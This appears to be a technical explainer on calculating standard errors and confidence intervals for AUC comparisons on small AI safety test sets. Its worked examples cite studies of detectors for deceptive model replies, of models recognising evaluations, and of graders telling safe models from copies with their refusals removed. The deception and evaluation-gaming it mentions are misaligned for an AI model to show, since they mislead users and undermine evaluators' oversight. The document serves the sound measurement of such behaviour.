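# How many labelled cases an AUC comparison between two AI models needs: sampling error on small red-team and dangerous-capability test sets

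## What an AUC measures and where AI safety evaluations report one

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC or AUROC) measures how well a numerical score separates two kinds of cases. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen case of one kind has a higher score than a randomly chosen case of the other. Radiologists use it to compare imaging systems, and machine learning researchers use it to compare classifiers. AI safety researchers use it to test whether a model can recognise an evaluation, whether a detector can pick out a deceptive reply, and whether a judge model's grades separate a safe model from a tampered one.

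Many of these tests use a few dozen cases. A team with thirty deceptive transcripts and thirty honest ones may publish an AUC of 0.91 for one model and 0.88 for another, and readers will conclude that the first model is better. The gap may be real or may come from which sixty transcripts the team happened to collect.

### From scores to a curve

Computing an AUC requires a label and a score for every case. The label is positive if the case has the property the evaluator is looking for, and negative otherwise. In a test for deception, for example, a deceptive reply is a positive case and an honest reply is a negative one. The score is a number that should be higher for positive cases. It is produced by a scorer, which may be an AI model, a judge model that grades text, a safety classifier, or a probe (a small classifier applied to another model's internal activity).

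Suppose AI model A reads ten replies and scores each from 0 to 1 for how deceptive it looks. The five deceptive replies get 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.55 and 0.4. The five honest replies get 0.6, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

To turn scores into decisions, an evaluator picks a threshold and flags every reply that scores at or above it. The share of positives that the threshold catches is the true positive rate, and the share of negatives that it flags by mistake is the false positive rate. A lower threshold catches more deception and raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate over all possible thresholds. For model A, lowering the threshold one reply at a time gives these points:

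| Threshold | Reply that it adds | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | deceptive | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.8 | deceptive | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.7 | deceptive | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.6 | honest | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.55 | deceptive | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | honest | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | deceptive | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | honest | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | honest | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | honest | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Each deceptive reply moves the curve up by 0.2, and each honest reply moves it right by 0.2. The area under the curve is therefore made up of five vertical strips, each 0.2 wide, one for each honest reply. The height of a strip is the share of deceptive replies that score higher than that honest reply. This share is 0.6 for the honest reply that scored 0.6, 0.8 for the one that scored 0.5, and 1 for the other three. The area is 0.2 × (0.6 + 0.8 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 0.88.

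### The same number as a count of pairs

Counting pairs gives the same answer without a curve. Pairing each of the five deceptive replies with each of the five honest ones makes 25 pairs. The honest reply at 0.6 scores below three deceptive replies, the one at 0.5 scores below four, and the other three score below all five. That makes 3 + 4 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 22 correctly ranked pairs, and 22/25 = 0.88. The three misranked pairs are the deceptive replies at 0.55 and 0.4 against the honest reply at 0.6, and the deceptive reply at 0.4 against the honest reply at 0.5.

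With m positive cases scoring x₁ to xₘ and n negative cases scoring y₁ to yₙ, the general formula is

AUC = (1 / mn) × Σᵢ Σⱼ S(xᵢ, yⱼ)

where S is 1 if the positive case scores higher, ½ if the two scores tie, and 0 if the negative case scores higher. The double sum is the Mann-Whitney statistic, also known as the Wilcoxon rank-sum statistic, which statisticians have used since the 1940s to test whether values in one group tend to exceed values in another. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained the equivalence to radiologists and built a standard error on it. The argument makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed.

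Ties matter when a scorer has only a few values to choose from. In Hanley and McNeil's worked example, one reader rated 109 brain scans on a five-point scale from definitely normal to definitely abnormal. The 51 abnormal and 58 normal scans make 2,958 pairs, of which 310 tie. Counting each tie as half a point gives a total of 2,642, an AUC of 0.893. A smooth curve fitted to the same ratings had an area of 0.911, because a coarse scale tends to slightly lower the AUC calculated from pairs.

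An AUC of 1 means that every positive case scores higher than every negative one, and random scores would give 0.5 on average. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all ten of model A's scores would leave its AUC at 0.88, but its accuracy at a fixed threshold of 0.5 would fall from 70% to 50% because it would no longer flag any cases. Researchers therefore often prefer AUC to accuracy for comparing scorers that use different scales. The AUC also does not depend on the proportion of positives in the population, although the precision of the estimate depends heavily on the number of positives in the test set.

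### Three uses in AI safety

In some evaluations the AI model is itself the classifier. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured whether models can tell a safety test from ordinary use, an ability that could let a model behave well only when tested. The study gave 12 models a set of 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real deployment. Each model answered up to five yes/no questions about a transcript, and its score was the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation. The score can take at most six values, so ties are common before a small correction is applied to the deployment scores. AUCs ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6.

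Other evaluations use a separate detector to rank a model's outputs or internal activity. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained five probes on the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. They tested the probes on AI Liar, a set of 27 deceptive and 27 honest cases. Each scenario has an honest and a deceptive version, and the reply is identical in both. In one pair, a sales assistant assures an allergic customer that a T-shirt contains no cotton, which is true under one set of background instructions and false under the other. The probes' AUCs ranged from 0.818 to 0.992.

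A detector can also work from text alone, using an AI model to read it. In *DECOR*, Cai, Yeh and colleagues (2026) built one that breaks the facts of a scenario into single statements and grades how far a reply omits, distorts, evades or blurs each one. They ran it with 15 AI models on 600 replies, 284 deceptive and 316 honest. The AUC was 0.875 with DeepSeek-V3.1, 0.974 with Claude Opus 4.6, and between 0.915 and 0.935 with six of the fifteen models. On a second set of only 47 dialogues, the same detector reached 0.654 with GPT-4o. An older detector scored 0.304 on that set, so it gave the honest dialogue the higher score in roughly 70% of pairs.

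The remaining use is to check whether a scoring tool can separate a safe model from an altered one. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) tested SimpleAudit, a tool in which one AI model questions a target model and another grades the conversation. They compared ordinary models with "abliterated" copies, which are altered to remove the tendency to refuse harmful requests. Each case was one complete run through eight scenarios, with 10 safe runs and 10 altered runs for each of three model sizes. With a 122-billion-parameter model as both questioner and grader, the AUCs were 1.00, 0.98 and 1.00. Ten safe runs and ten altered runs make 100 pairs, so an AUC of 0.98 corresponds to about two pairs in the wrong order. A single low-scoring safe run accounts for the overlap.

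The meaning of a difference between two AUCs therefore depends on the evaluation. In EvalDetectBench, a higher AUC means that a model is better at spotting tests, which is a concern for evaluators. In DECOR, it means a better lie detector. In the SimpleAudit check, the AUC describes the grading setup and does not rank the target models.

The AUC also averages over thresholds that nobody would use in practice. Bajwa and Poesio's best probe for high-stakes conversations had an AUC of 0.774 on a set of real dialogues. At a threshold that allowed a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 5.1% of the high-stakes dialogues. That detection rate would matter more than the AUC to a company that monitors millions of conversations.

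### Results that are not AUCs

Much of the published evidence on AI risk consists of success rates. Red-teaming, the attempt to make a model misbehave, usually yields an attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that drew a harmful answer. Tests of dangerous capabilities often report the share of tasks that a model completed. Both are proportions of a single group of cases, with no second class to rank against, so they need the standard errors and tests for proportions rather than those for an AUC.

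Papers often report both AUCs and rates. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses AUC to measure how well 37 open-weight models recognise an evaluation, and compliance rates to measure how 35 models respond to harmful requests from HarmBench, a public red-teaming set. Gautam and colleagues also report both AUCs and how often a model fails in the most severe way. The Norwegian model Borealis, at 27 billion parameters, fails this way 15.3% of the time and Google's Gemma 3, at the same size, 22.8%, and AUC formulas do not apply to a comparison of these two rates.

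Red-team material produces an AUC once a scorer ranks it. If people label 200 replies as harmful or harmless and a safety classifier scores each one, the classifier has an AUC on those 200 replies, but the attacked model still has only an attack success rate.

### Why positive cases are scarce

Evaluators can easily collect honest replies and harmless requests in bulk, but confirmed examples of the behaviour that worries them are harder to get. This is partly because developers train models to be helpful and honest, so researchers who want deceptive replies often have to provoke them with fictional scenarios or pressure. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that this undermines the label, since a model that plays a liar on request may not intend to mislead anyone. They raise a similar doubt about a model trained to give wrong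 answers to users named Alice, which may do so only as a trained reflex. They conclude that the field currently lacks the confidently labelled examples it needs of strategic deception, where a model tries to create a false belief for some purpose.

Cai and colleagues found 284 positives among 600 replies, using prompts that push a model towards deception and labelling visible manipulation of facts without considering intent. That choice is defensible, but it produces a large sample of something broader than what Smith and colleagues want to detect.

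Expert labelling is also slow. Two specialists independently labelled the model's stated reasoning and its reply for each of the 600 outputs in DECOR, making 2,400 judgements in all, and then settled 86 disagreements by discussion. Gautam and colleagues describe public agencies for which a labelled safety set in their own language or sector may cost too much to build or may conflict with data-handling rules. Evaluators who test for weapons knowledge have reason to keep their cases private, so outside groups can seldom add to them.

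### Cases as a sample

An evaluator who scores ten replies usually wants to learn about the population those replies represent, such as all the replies that a certain kind of scenario would produce. The true AUC is the value that the scorer would get with an unlimited supply of cases from that population, and the AUC on a test set estimates this value.

With only ten cases, removing one can noticeably change the AUC even though the model stays the same. Without the deceptive reply scored 0.4, model A would have ranked 19 of 20 pairs correctly, for an AUC of 0.95. Without the deceptive reply scored 0.9, it would have ranked 17 of 20 correctly, for an AUC of 0.85. The 25 pairs are also not independent observations, because each reply appears in five of them and one odd reply can cause several to be misranked. Likewise, the 137,529 pairs in EvalDetectBench come from only 746 transcripts and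 are not independent.

An AUC also depends on the population from which the evaluator draws cases. One of Bajwa and Poesio's probes had an AUC of 0.992 on AI Liar and 0.654 on a set of role-played lies. In EvalDetectBench, changing which model wrote the deployment transcripts could change the ranking of the models under test. Sampling theory covers chance variation between samples from one population, not whether the evaluator chose the right population.

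The standard error is how far an estimate typically falls from the true value because of which cases happened to be sampled. Hanley and McNeil's AUC of 0.893, estimated from 109 scans, had a standard error of 0.032, which is as large as many of the gaps that AI evaluations report.

A confidence interval is a range around the estimate that expresses the same uncertainty. Bajwa and Poesio's weakest probe on AI Liar had an AUC of 0.818, with a 95% interval from 0.70 to 0.93. On the role-playing set, which had 371 cases in each class, the same probe's interval was much narrower, from 0.51 to 0.60.

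Coverage is the share of repeated studies in which a confidence interval contains the true value. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage, but some common methods have lower coverage when there are few cases, so their intervals overstate the precision of the estimate.

Power is the probability that a statistical test detects a true difference of a stated size. Researchers commonly plan for 80%. A comparison with 20% power misses a real difference of that size four times out of five, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that two models perform equally well.

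## Calculating the standard error of one AUC

Model A ranked 22 of 25 pairs of replies correctly, for an AUC of 0.88. The 25 pairs come from only ten replies, so many pairs share a reply and are not independent. The standard error formula for a proportion p from k independent trials, √(p(1 − p)/k), gives √(0.88 × 0.12/25) = 0.065, which is too small. Methods that allow for the overlap between pairs put the standard error of model A's AUC between about 0.10 and 0.12.

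### How shared cases add to the variance

The variance is the square of the standard error. It is the average squared distance between the estimated AUC and the true one, A, over repeated samples. Each pair has an error, which is its score S (1, ½ or 0) minus A, and the error of the estimate is the average of the 25 pair errors. Squaring that average produces 25 × 25 = 625 products, because every pair's error multiplies every other pair's error and its own. Brunner and Konietschke (2024), in *An unbiased rank-based estimator of the Mann-Whitney variance*, sort such products by what the two pairs have in common. For model A's ten replies, the count is:

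| What the two pairs share | Number of products | Average value of the product |
|---|---|---|
| Both replies (a pair with itself) | 25 | A(1 − A) |
| The deceptive reply only | 100 | Vpos |
| The honest reply only | 100 | Vneg |
| Nothing | 400 | 0 |

Two pairs with no reply in common are independent, so their errors cancel on average. But a model that misranks one pair is more likely to misrank another that contains the same deceptive reply. The deceptive reply that model A scored at 0.4 ranked below the honest replies at 0.6 and 0.5, and it would also rank below any new honest reply that scored above 0.4.

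Vpos measures how strong this effect is. Every deceptive reply has a true placement value, the chance that it outscores a randomly drawn honest reply, and Vpos is the variance of these values across all deceptive replies. If every deceptive reply were equally easy to recognise, Vpos would be zero and sharing one would not increase the standard error. Vneg is the same quantity for honest replies.

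With m positives and n negatives, adding up the products and dividing by their number gives the exact variance:

Variance = [A(1 − A) + (n − 1)Vpos + (m − 1)Vneg] / mn

If scores can tie, A(1 − A) shrinks by a quarter of the probability that a random positive and a random negative tie. Brunner and Konietschke credit David van Dantzig with the formula for untied scores, in 1951, and Donald Bamber with the version for ties, in 1975. With more than a few dozen cases in each class, it is close to a simpler expression:

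Variance ≈ Vpos/m + Vneg/n

One part comes from the positives and the other from the negatives. Extra negatives reduce only the second part, however many the evaluator collects.

### DeLong's method, step by step

The true placement values are unknown, but each case has an observed one: the share of the other class that it is ranked correctly against. DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988), in *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves*, proposed a method that uses the variances of the observed values in place of Vpos and Vneg. For model A the placement values are:

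| Score of deceptive reply | Placement value | Score of honest reply | Placement value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 0.55 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1 |

Each list averages 0.88, which is the AUC. Three of the deceptive replies' values are 0.12 above that average, one is 0.08 below it and one is 0.28 below it. The squares of these differences add up to 0.128, and dividing by one less than the number of replies gives a variance of 0.128/4 = 0.032. The honest replies have the same five values in another order, so their variance is also 0.032.

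Dividing each variance by the size of its class and adding the results gives 0.032/5 + 0.032/5 = 0.0128. The standard error is the square root of this sum, 0.113, which is about 1.7 times the coin-toss figure.

The method handles ties by adding half a point to the placement values of both cases in a tied pair. It gives a standard error of 0.031 for the 109 brain scans in Hanley and McNeil's example. Their own calculation from the same ratings gave 0.032.

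Many programs offer DeLong's method, and Stata's ROC analysis command, *roctab*, uses it by default. It also appears under another name. Kampf, Vogel and colleagues (2025), in *A new confidence interval based on the theory of U-statistics*, proved that, for scores without ties, DeLong's interval is identical to Pranab Sen's older "Mann-Whitney interval". They point out that an earlier study had compared the two as if they were different methods.

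### What goes wrong with very few cases

An observed placement value is itself an estimate. Model A's deceptive replies each faced only five honest ones, so their placement values vary partly because of which five those were. This noise belongs in the variance of the AUC once. DeLong's method counts it twice, because it enters through the positives and again through the negatives. Brunner and Konietschke give the average excess as

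[A(1 − A) − Vpos − Vneg] / mn

for scores without ties. With ties, A(1 − A) shrinks here by the same amount as in the exact variance formula. The excess is never negative in either case. If scores in both classes follow normal distributions with equal spread and the true AUC is 0.80, the formula implies that DeLong's variance is about 6.5% too high with ten cases per class and 1.4% too high with fifty.

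Bamber's estimator removes the double count. Brunner and Konietschke showed that it can be computed with a short calculation from placement values, is correct on average whenever each class has at least two cases, and is never negative. In their simulations with ten cases per class, it was the most accurate, or nearly the most accurate, of the three estimators they compared. For model A, Bamber's estimator gives a variance of 0.0094 and a standard error of 0.097, compared with DeLong's standard error of 0.113.

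A variance estimate that is correct on average can still give standard errors that are too small on average. Cleves (2002), *Comparative assessment of three common algorithms for estimating the variance*, ran the DeLong, Bamber and Hanley-McNeil methods on 5,000 simulated data sets for each of 100 combinations of sample size, overlap and spread. With ten cases per class, all three tended to give standard errors that were too small, especially when the classes were far apart. This included Bamber's method, whose variance is correct on average. The result is compatible with Brunner and Konietschke's because they averaged variances, while Cleves averaged standard errors. A variance estimate from ten cases per class fluctuates a great deal, and the average of the square roots of fluctuating numbers is always below the square root of their average.

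With continuous scores and more than about 30 cases per class, Cleves found little difference between the methods. On scales of four to eight grades, the Hanley-McNeil method gave larger standard errors than DeLong's or Bamber's, and often overestimated the true value, because its formula has no term for ties. Judge models that grade on a short scale produce this kind of data, so DeLong's or Bamber's method suits their scores better.

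### A standard error from the AUC and the class sizes

Papers often publish an AUC and the number of cases but not the individual scores, and a reader then cannot work out the placement values. Hanley and McNeil offered a formula that needs only the published numbers:

Standard error = √{[A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q1 − A²) + (n − 1)(Q2 − A²)] / mn}

with Q1 = A/(2 − A) and Q2 = 2A²/(1 + A)

Q1 is the probability that two random positives both outscore one random negative, and Q2 is the probability that one random positive outscores two random negatives. Q1 − A² equals Vneg and Q2 − A² equals Vpos, so the square-root formula is exact for untied scores. The calculated standard error is approximate because the expressions for Q1 and Q2 are approximations and the estimated AUC is used for A.

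For model A, Q1 is 0.88/1.12 = 0.786 and Q2 is 2 × 0.7744/1.88 = 0.824. The sum in square brackets is 0.1056 + 4 × 0.0113 + 4 × 0.0494 = 0.349. Dividing by 25 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.118, slightly above the 0.113 from DeLong's method.

The expressions for Q1 and Q2 assume that scores in both classes follow exponential distributions, in which most values are near zero and a few are much higher. At an AUC of 0.80, the positives' mean score is four times the negatives'. Real scores need not look exponential, because the AUC depends only on their order. The expressions still hold if one order-preserving rescaling would make both classes exponential.

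Hanley and McNeil chose this model out of caution, because it gave slightly larger standard errors than normal and gamma distributions did for AUCs of 0.80 or more. Kampf and colleagues' simulations can be used to check the formula on normally distributed scores. With ten cases per class and a true AUC of 0.76, the AUCs in 10,000 simulated test sets had a standard deviation of 0.108, and the formula gives 0.110. At a true AUC of 0.92, the simulated standard deviation was 0.061, and the formula gives 0.066. With 100 cases per class at that same AUC, the two figures were 0.0185 and 0.0201.

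For equal class sizes, the formula gives these standard errors:

| Cases in each class | AUC 0.80 | AUC 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.063 | 0.046 |
| 50 | 0.045 | 0.032 |
| 100 | 0.031 | 0.023 |
| 250 | 0.020 | 0.014 |

Halving the standard error takes about four times as many cases. A higher AUC has a smaller standard error because most placement values are then close to 1 and vary little.

The same formula puts approximate errors on several of the evaluations in the previous section, if their cases are independent:

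| Evaluation | Positives and negatives | AUC | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bajwa and Poesio, weakest probe on AI Liar | 27 and 27 | 0.818 | 0.058 |
| Gautam and colleagues, one model size | 10 and 10 | 0.98 | 0.033 |
| Li and colleagues, lowest-scoring models | 413 and 333 | 0.76 | 0.017 |
| Cai and colleagues, with DeepSeek-V3.1 | 284 and 316 | 0.875 | 0.015 |

For the probe, 0.818 plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a range from 0.70 to 0.93, which matches the interval Bajwa and Poesio published. If Cai and colleagues' smaller set of 47 dialogues was split almost evenly between honest and deceptive, the AUC of 0.654 on that set has a standard error of about 0.08.

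Six of the 15 models that Cai and colleagues ran had AUCs between 0.915 and 0.935 on the 600 replies. A single AUC in that range has a standard error of about 0.012, so the six AUCs span less than two standard errors. This does not show that the six models are equal, because they were tested on the same replies and a comparison has to account for the correlation between their errors.

None of the methods described so far gives a useful standard error when the measured AUC is exactly 1. All the placement values are then 1, so their variance is zero and the calculated standard error is also zero. Gautam and colleagues obtained an AUC of 1 for two of their three model sizes, with ten safe and ten altered runs per size. If the true AUC had been 0.95, the standard error would have been about 0.05, so a perfect score on 20 runs is weak evidence of perfect separation.

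### Why the smaller class sets the precision

Safety test sets are often lopsided because negatives are easy to collect. Suppose an evaluator has 20 deceptive replies and the AUC is 0.80. With 20 honest replies, the Hanley-McNeil standard error is 0.071. Raising the number of honest replies to 980 lowers it only to 0.060. With 40 replies of each kind, 80 in all, it is 0.050.

The error stops falling because the positives' contribution to the variance, Vpos/m, does not depend on the number of negatives. In this example Vpos is 0.071 and m is 20, so the error cannot fall below √(0.071/20), or just under 0.060, however many honest replies are added.

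*Inventing a coin-flip classifier* (2023) describes a larger test set, modelled on a contest to detect melanoma, in which only 51 of 3,000 cases are positive. At an AUC of 0.90, the Hanley-McNeil standard error is 0.029, about the same as with 61 positives and 61 negatives. If the 3,000 cases were split evenly between positives and negatives, the standard error would be 0.006.

The size of this effect depends on which class is scarce, at least according to the Hanley-McNeil formula. The next table compares the formula's results at an AUC of 0.80 with those from a model in which both classes' scores are normally distributed with equal spread.

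| Smaller and larger class | Hanley-McNeil, positives scarce | Hanley-McNeil, negatives scarce | Equal-variance normal, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 20 | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.070 |
| 20 and 40 | 0.066 | 0.056 | 0.060 |
| 20 and 100 | 0.062 | 0.046 | 0.053 |
| 20 and 980 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.049 |

In the exponential model, the positives are far more spread out than the negatives, so Vpos is 0.071 and Vneg is 0.027. A shortage of positives therefore increases the standard error more than a shortage of negatives. In the normal model, both variances are 0.047. The sum of Vpos and Vneg is nearly the same in the two models, at 0.098 and 0.094, so they give similar standard errors for balanced test sets. Their standard errors differ for unbalanced sets because the sum is split differently between Vpos and Vneg.

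The Hanley-McNeil standard error depends on which class is called positive, which is a problem because that choice can be arbitrary. An evaluator with 20 deceptive and 980 honest replies could make honesty the positive class and reverse the scores. The data and the AUC would stay the same, but the standard error would fall from 0.060 to 0.038.

Real scores may not divide the variance between positives and negatives as the exponential model predicts. In Hanley and McNeil's brain scans, the placement values have a variance of 0.032 for the abnormal scans and 0.019 for the normal ones, while the model predicts 0.045 and 0.009 at that AUC. The model's total is about right (0.054 against 0.050), but it overstates the variance for the abnormal scans and halves it for the normal ones. These errors nearly cancel in the standard error with 51 abnormal and 58 normal scans, but they would not with 20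 of one and 980 of the other.

DeLong's and Bamber's methods are therefore better for a lopsided test set when the scores are available, because they estimate the two variances separately. A reader who has only the class sizes can run the Hanley-McNeil formula twice, swapping the class sizes the second time, and use the larger standard error.

### Upper limits on the standard error

Hanley and McNeil chose a cautious model, but their formula can still underestimate the variance. Brunner and Konietschke object that other distributions produce larger variances, and that there is no theoretical reason for the formula to converge on the right value when scores are not exponential.

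A true upper limit follows from an inequality of van Dantzig's: Vpos and Vneg together never exceed A(1 − A). In the exact variance formula, the multipliers of Vpos and Vneg are both at most one less than the size of the larger class. The sum in square brackets therefore cannot exceed A(1 − A) times the size of the larger class. Dividing by mn leaves

Variance ≤ A(1 − A) / N

where N is the size of the smaller class. Birnbaum and Klose (1957), in *Bounds for the Variance of the Mann-Whitney Statistic*, published upper and lower bounds of this kind and credited van Dantzig with those that hold for any pair of distributions.

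Scores reach this limit only in an unusual case. Suppose a detector ranks 80% of deceptive replies above every honest reply and the other 20% below all of them. Its AUC on a test set is then the share of deceptive replies that rank above the honest ones, so each deceptive reply is one trial with an 80% chance of success, and the honest replies add no information. With 20 deceptive replies, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/20) = 0.089.

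Bamber found a tighter limit for better-behaved scorers. Kottas, Kuss and Zapf (2014), in *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve (AUC)*, give it for equal class sizes as

Maximum variance = A(1 − A) / (0.75 × total cases − 1)

It requires that a higher score never makes a case less likely to be positive, which rules out the odd detector above. The limit on the standard error is 0.127 for model A, and 0.066 for 25 cases per class at an AUC of 0.80.

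A detector might plausibly catch one style of deception and miss the rest, and the Hanley-McNeil standard error can be too small for it. Such a detector would behave roughly like one that recognises 60% of deceptive replies with certainty and scores the other 40% no differently from honest ones. The AUC is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80, and the standard error is very close to Bamber's limit. With 25 replies per class, the standard error is 0.066, against a Hanley-McNeil figure of 0.063. With 20 deceptive and 980 honest replies, it is 0.068, against 0.060.

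Bamber's limit in this form uses only the total number of cases, so it is unreliable when the classes are unequal in size. For 20 positives and 980 negatives at an AUC of 0.80, it gives a standard error of 0.015, about a quarter of the Hanley-McNeil value. In simulations by Kottas and colleagues with nine cases of one class for every case of the other, intervals based on the limit had a median coverage of only 76%.

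A cruder rule, which doesn't require knowing the AUC, puts a rough ceiling of 1/(2√N) on the standard error, where N is the number of cases in the smaller class. Pollet and McDermott (2026) used it in *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* to choose prediction tasks for comparing 12 algorithms on hospital records. They required N to be at least 150 for randomly generated tasks and 40 for clinical ones, which correspond to ceilings of 0.041 and 0.079. The rule treats the AUC as a proportion from N coin tosses, for which the variance is greatest at A = 0.5. Pollet and McDermott call it a heuristic and note that the actual error depends on both class sizes and the distribution of scores.

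The rule is safer than their argument for it suggests. Since A(1 − A) is never more than ¼, van Dantzig's inequality guarantees that the true standard error of an AUC from independent cases never exceeds 1/(2√N). The drawback is that the ceiling is high, as a comparison of the limits shows:

| AUC and cases | Hanley-McNeil | Bamber's limit | √(A(1 − A)/N) | 1/(2√N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 25 per class | 0.063 | 0.066 | 0.080 | 0.100 |
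| 0.90, 25 per class | 0.046 | 0.050 | 0.060 | 0.100 |
| 0.80, 250 per class | 0.020 | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.032 |
| 0.80, 20 positives and 980 negatives | 0.060 | does not apply | 0.089 | 0.112 |

For balanced classes, the quick rule overstates the Hanley-McNeil error by a factor of about 1.6 at an AUC of 0.80 and 2.2 at 0.90. One of Pollet and McDermott's clinical tasks, predicting circulatory failure, had 45 positives among roughly 5,200 cases, and the algorithms' average AUC was 0.792. For this task, the rule gives a standard error of 0.075 and the Hanley-McNeil formula gives 0.040. The rule works for discarding test sets that are far too small before anyone has run a model. Once an AUC is available, √(A(1 − A)/N) is just as easy to calculate and always at least as close to the Hanley-McNeil error.

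### When the class sizes are random

All these formulas treat the numbers of positives and negatives as fixed. They are fixed when an evaluator decides in advance to write 27 deceptive and 27 honest scenarios, but often the evaluator controls only the total. For example, Cai and colleagues collected 600 replies and learned from the labels that 284 were deceptive. Another 600 replies would have contained a somewhat different number of deceptive ones.

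Uncertainty about the split between the two classes matters little once the test set is finished. The estimated AUC is correct on average whatever the split, so the uncertainty adds no error beyond what the actual class sizes imply. An evaluator can put the observed counts into DeLong's formula as usual.

Kampf and colleagues derived an alternative variance that treats the split as random, and compared the resulting 95% intervals with DeLong's. In one set of simulations with 200 test cases, the new intervals had an average width of 0.133, against 0.138 for DeLong's. With 2,000 cases, the widths were 0.0428 and 0.0429. On 5,402 hospital test cases, both methods gave an interval from 0.562 to 0.594 around an AUC of 0.578. With only 20 test cases, the new intervals were much narrower, at 0.29 against 0.49, but they missed the true value far more often, so the new method doesn't help with small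 test sets.

Random variation in the split between positives and negatives matters more before the data are collected than after. Suppose a team plans to label 200 replies and expects 5% of them to be deceptive. It will find 10 positives on average, but a count from 4 to 16 would not be unusual. At an AUC of 0.80, the Hanley-McNeil standard error is 0.134 with 4 positives, 0.085 with 10 and 0.068 with 16. The team can fix the number of positives in advance by labelling replies until it reaches that number.

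### Scorers that learn from data

The standard error measures only the uncertainty that comes from the choice of test cases. A probe or classifier also depends on its training cases, and a different training set would have produced one with a different true AUC.

Kampf and colleagues measured how much limited training data lowers the AUC of logistic regression. They trained classifiers on 800 simulated cases with 100 features each and tested them on 200 more. The classifiers had an average AUC of 0.682, while one with the true coefficients would have reached 0.74. The AUC estimates had a standard deviation of 0.039, so the shortfall from limited training data was larger than the typical sampling error.

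DeLong's method described the fitted classifiers well in these simulations, but it could not detect the shortfall. The standard error for a probe trained on a few hundred examples therefore applies only to that probe. It does not measure how well the same training method would work with different or more data.

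## Choosing a confidence interval that works with few cases

The usual 95% confidence interval, called a Wald interval, is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Model A has an AUC of 0.88 and a standard error of 0.113 by DeLong's method, so its Wald interval runs from 0.66 to 1.10, even though an AUC cannot exceed 1. Kottas and colleagues note that the statistics program SAS cuts such an interval off at 1, but this doesn't change the lower limit, which is the bigger problem.

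The standard error of 0.113 applies if the true AUC is near 0.88, and estimates vary more when the true AUC is closer to 0.5. If model A's true AUC were 0.66, the Hanley-McNeil formula would give a standard error of 0.18 for five cases per class. A result of 0.88 would then be only 1.2 standard errors too high, which happens often. The data therefore do not rule out a true AUC of 0.66 or somewhat lower.

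### The logit interval

A common remedy is to calculate the interval on another scale and convert it back. The logit of an AUC is the logarithm of its odds:

logit(A) = ln[A / (1 − A)]

Standard error of logit(A) = (standard error of A) / [A(1 − A)]

For model A, the logit is ln(0.88/0.12) = 1.99 and its standard error is 0.113/0.1056 = 1.07. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a range from −0.11 to 4.09. Converting each limit L back to an AUC with A = e^L/(1 + e^L) gives an interval from 0.47 to 0.98.

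The converted limits always lie between 0 and 1. The logit scale stretches distances near 1, so the step from 0.98 to 0.99 is as long as the step from 0.50 to 0.67. An interval that is symmetric on the logit scale therefore extends further below the estimate than above it on the AUC scale. For model A, it extends 0.41 below and 0.10 above. This suits how AUCs vary between samples, because an AUC near 1 can fall much further than it can rise.

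Model A's logit interval includes 0.5, so ten replies are too few to show that the model does better than guessing. An exact test leads to the same conclusion. Five deceptive and five honest replies can appear in 252 orders, and only seven of them rank 22 or more of the 25 pairs correctly. Random scores would do that well 2.8% of the time. Counting equally extreme results in the other direction doubles this to 5.6%, just above the conventional 5% threshold. The Wald interval's lower limit of 0.66 makes the evidence look much stronger.

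### Coverage in simulated test sets

Kottas and colleagues compared ten intervals on simulated test sets of 40, 100 and 200 cases. Half the cases were positive, scores in both classes followed normal distributions with equal spread, and the true AUC was close to 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. For most methods they drew 10,000 data sets per setting.

In simulations with 40 cases and a true AUC of 0.9, three common intervals fell well short of 95% coverage. The Mann-Whitney interval, which is DeLong's under an older name, had 89% coverage, and the interval with Bamber's standard error had 88%. The third assumes that scores are normal in each class and had only 90% coverage, even though the simulated scores were normal. All three are symmetric around the estimate. They reached about 95% only with 200 cases and a true AUC of 0.7.

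The logit interval had coverage of up to 96% with 40 cases and about 95% with 100 or 200. Its advantage shrinks as test sets grow. In a set of 141 patients, a blood marker for pancreatic cancer had an AUC of 0.86. The logit interval was 0.790 to 0.911, and the Mann-Whitney interval was 0.802 to 0.921.

The logit interval is less affected by imbalanced test sets than its main alternative, the modified Wald interval based on Bamber's variance limit. With nine cases of one class for every case of the other, median coverage was slightly below 95% for the logit interval and 76% for the modified Wald interval. Kottas and colleagues recommend the modified Wald interval only for roughly balanced sets, where its advantage is that it does not need individual scores.

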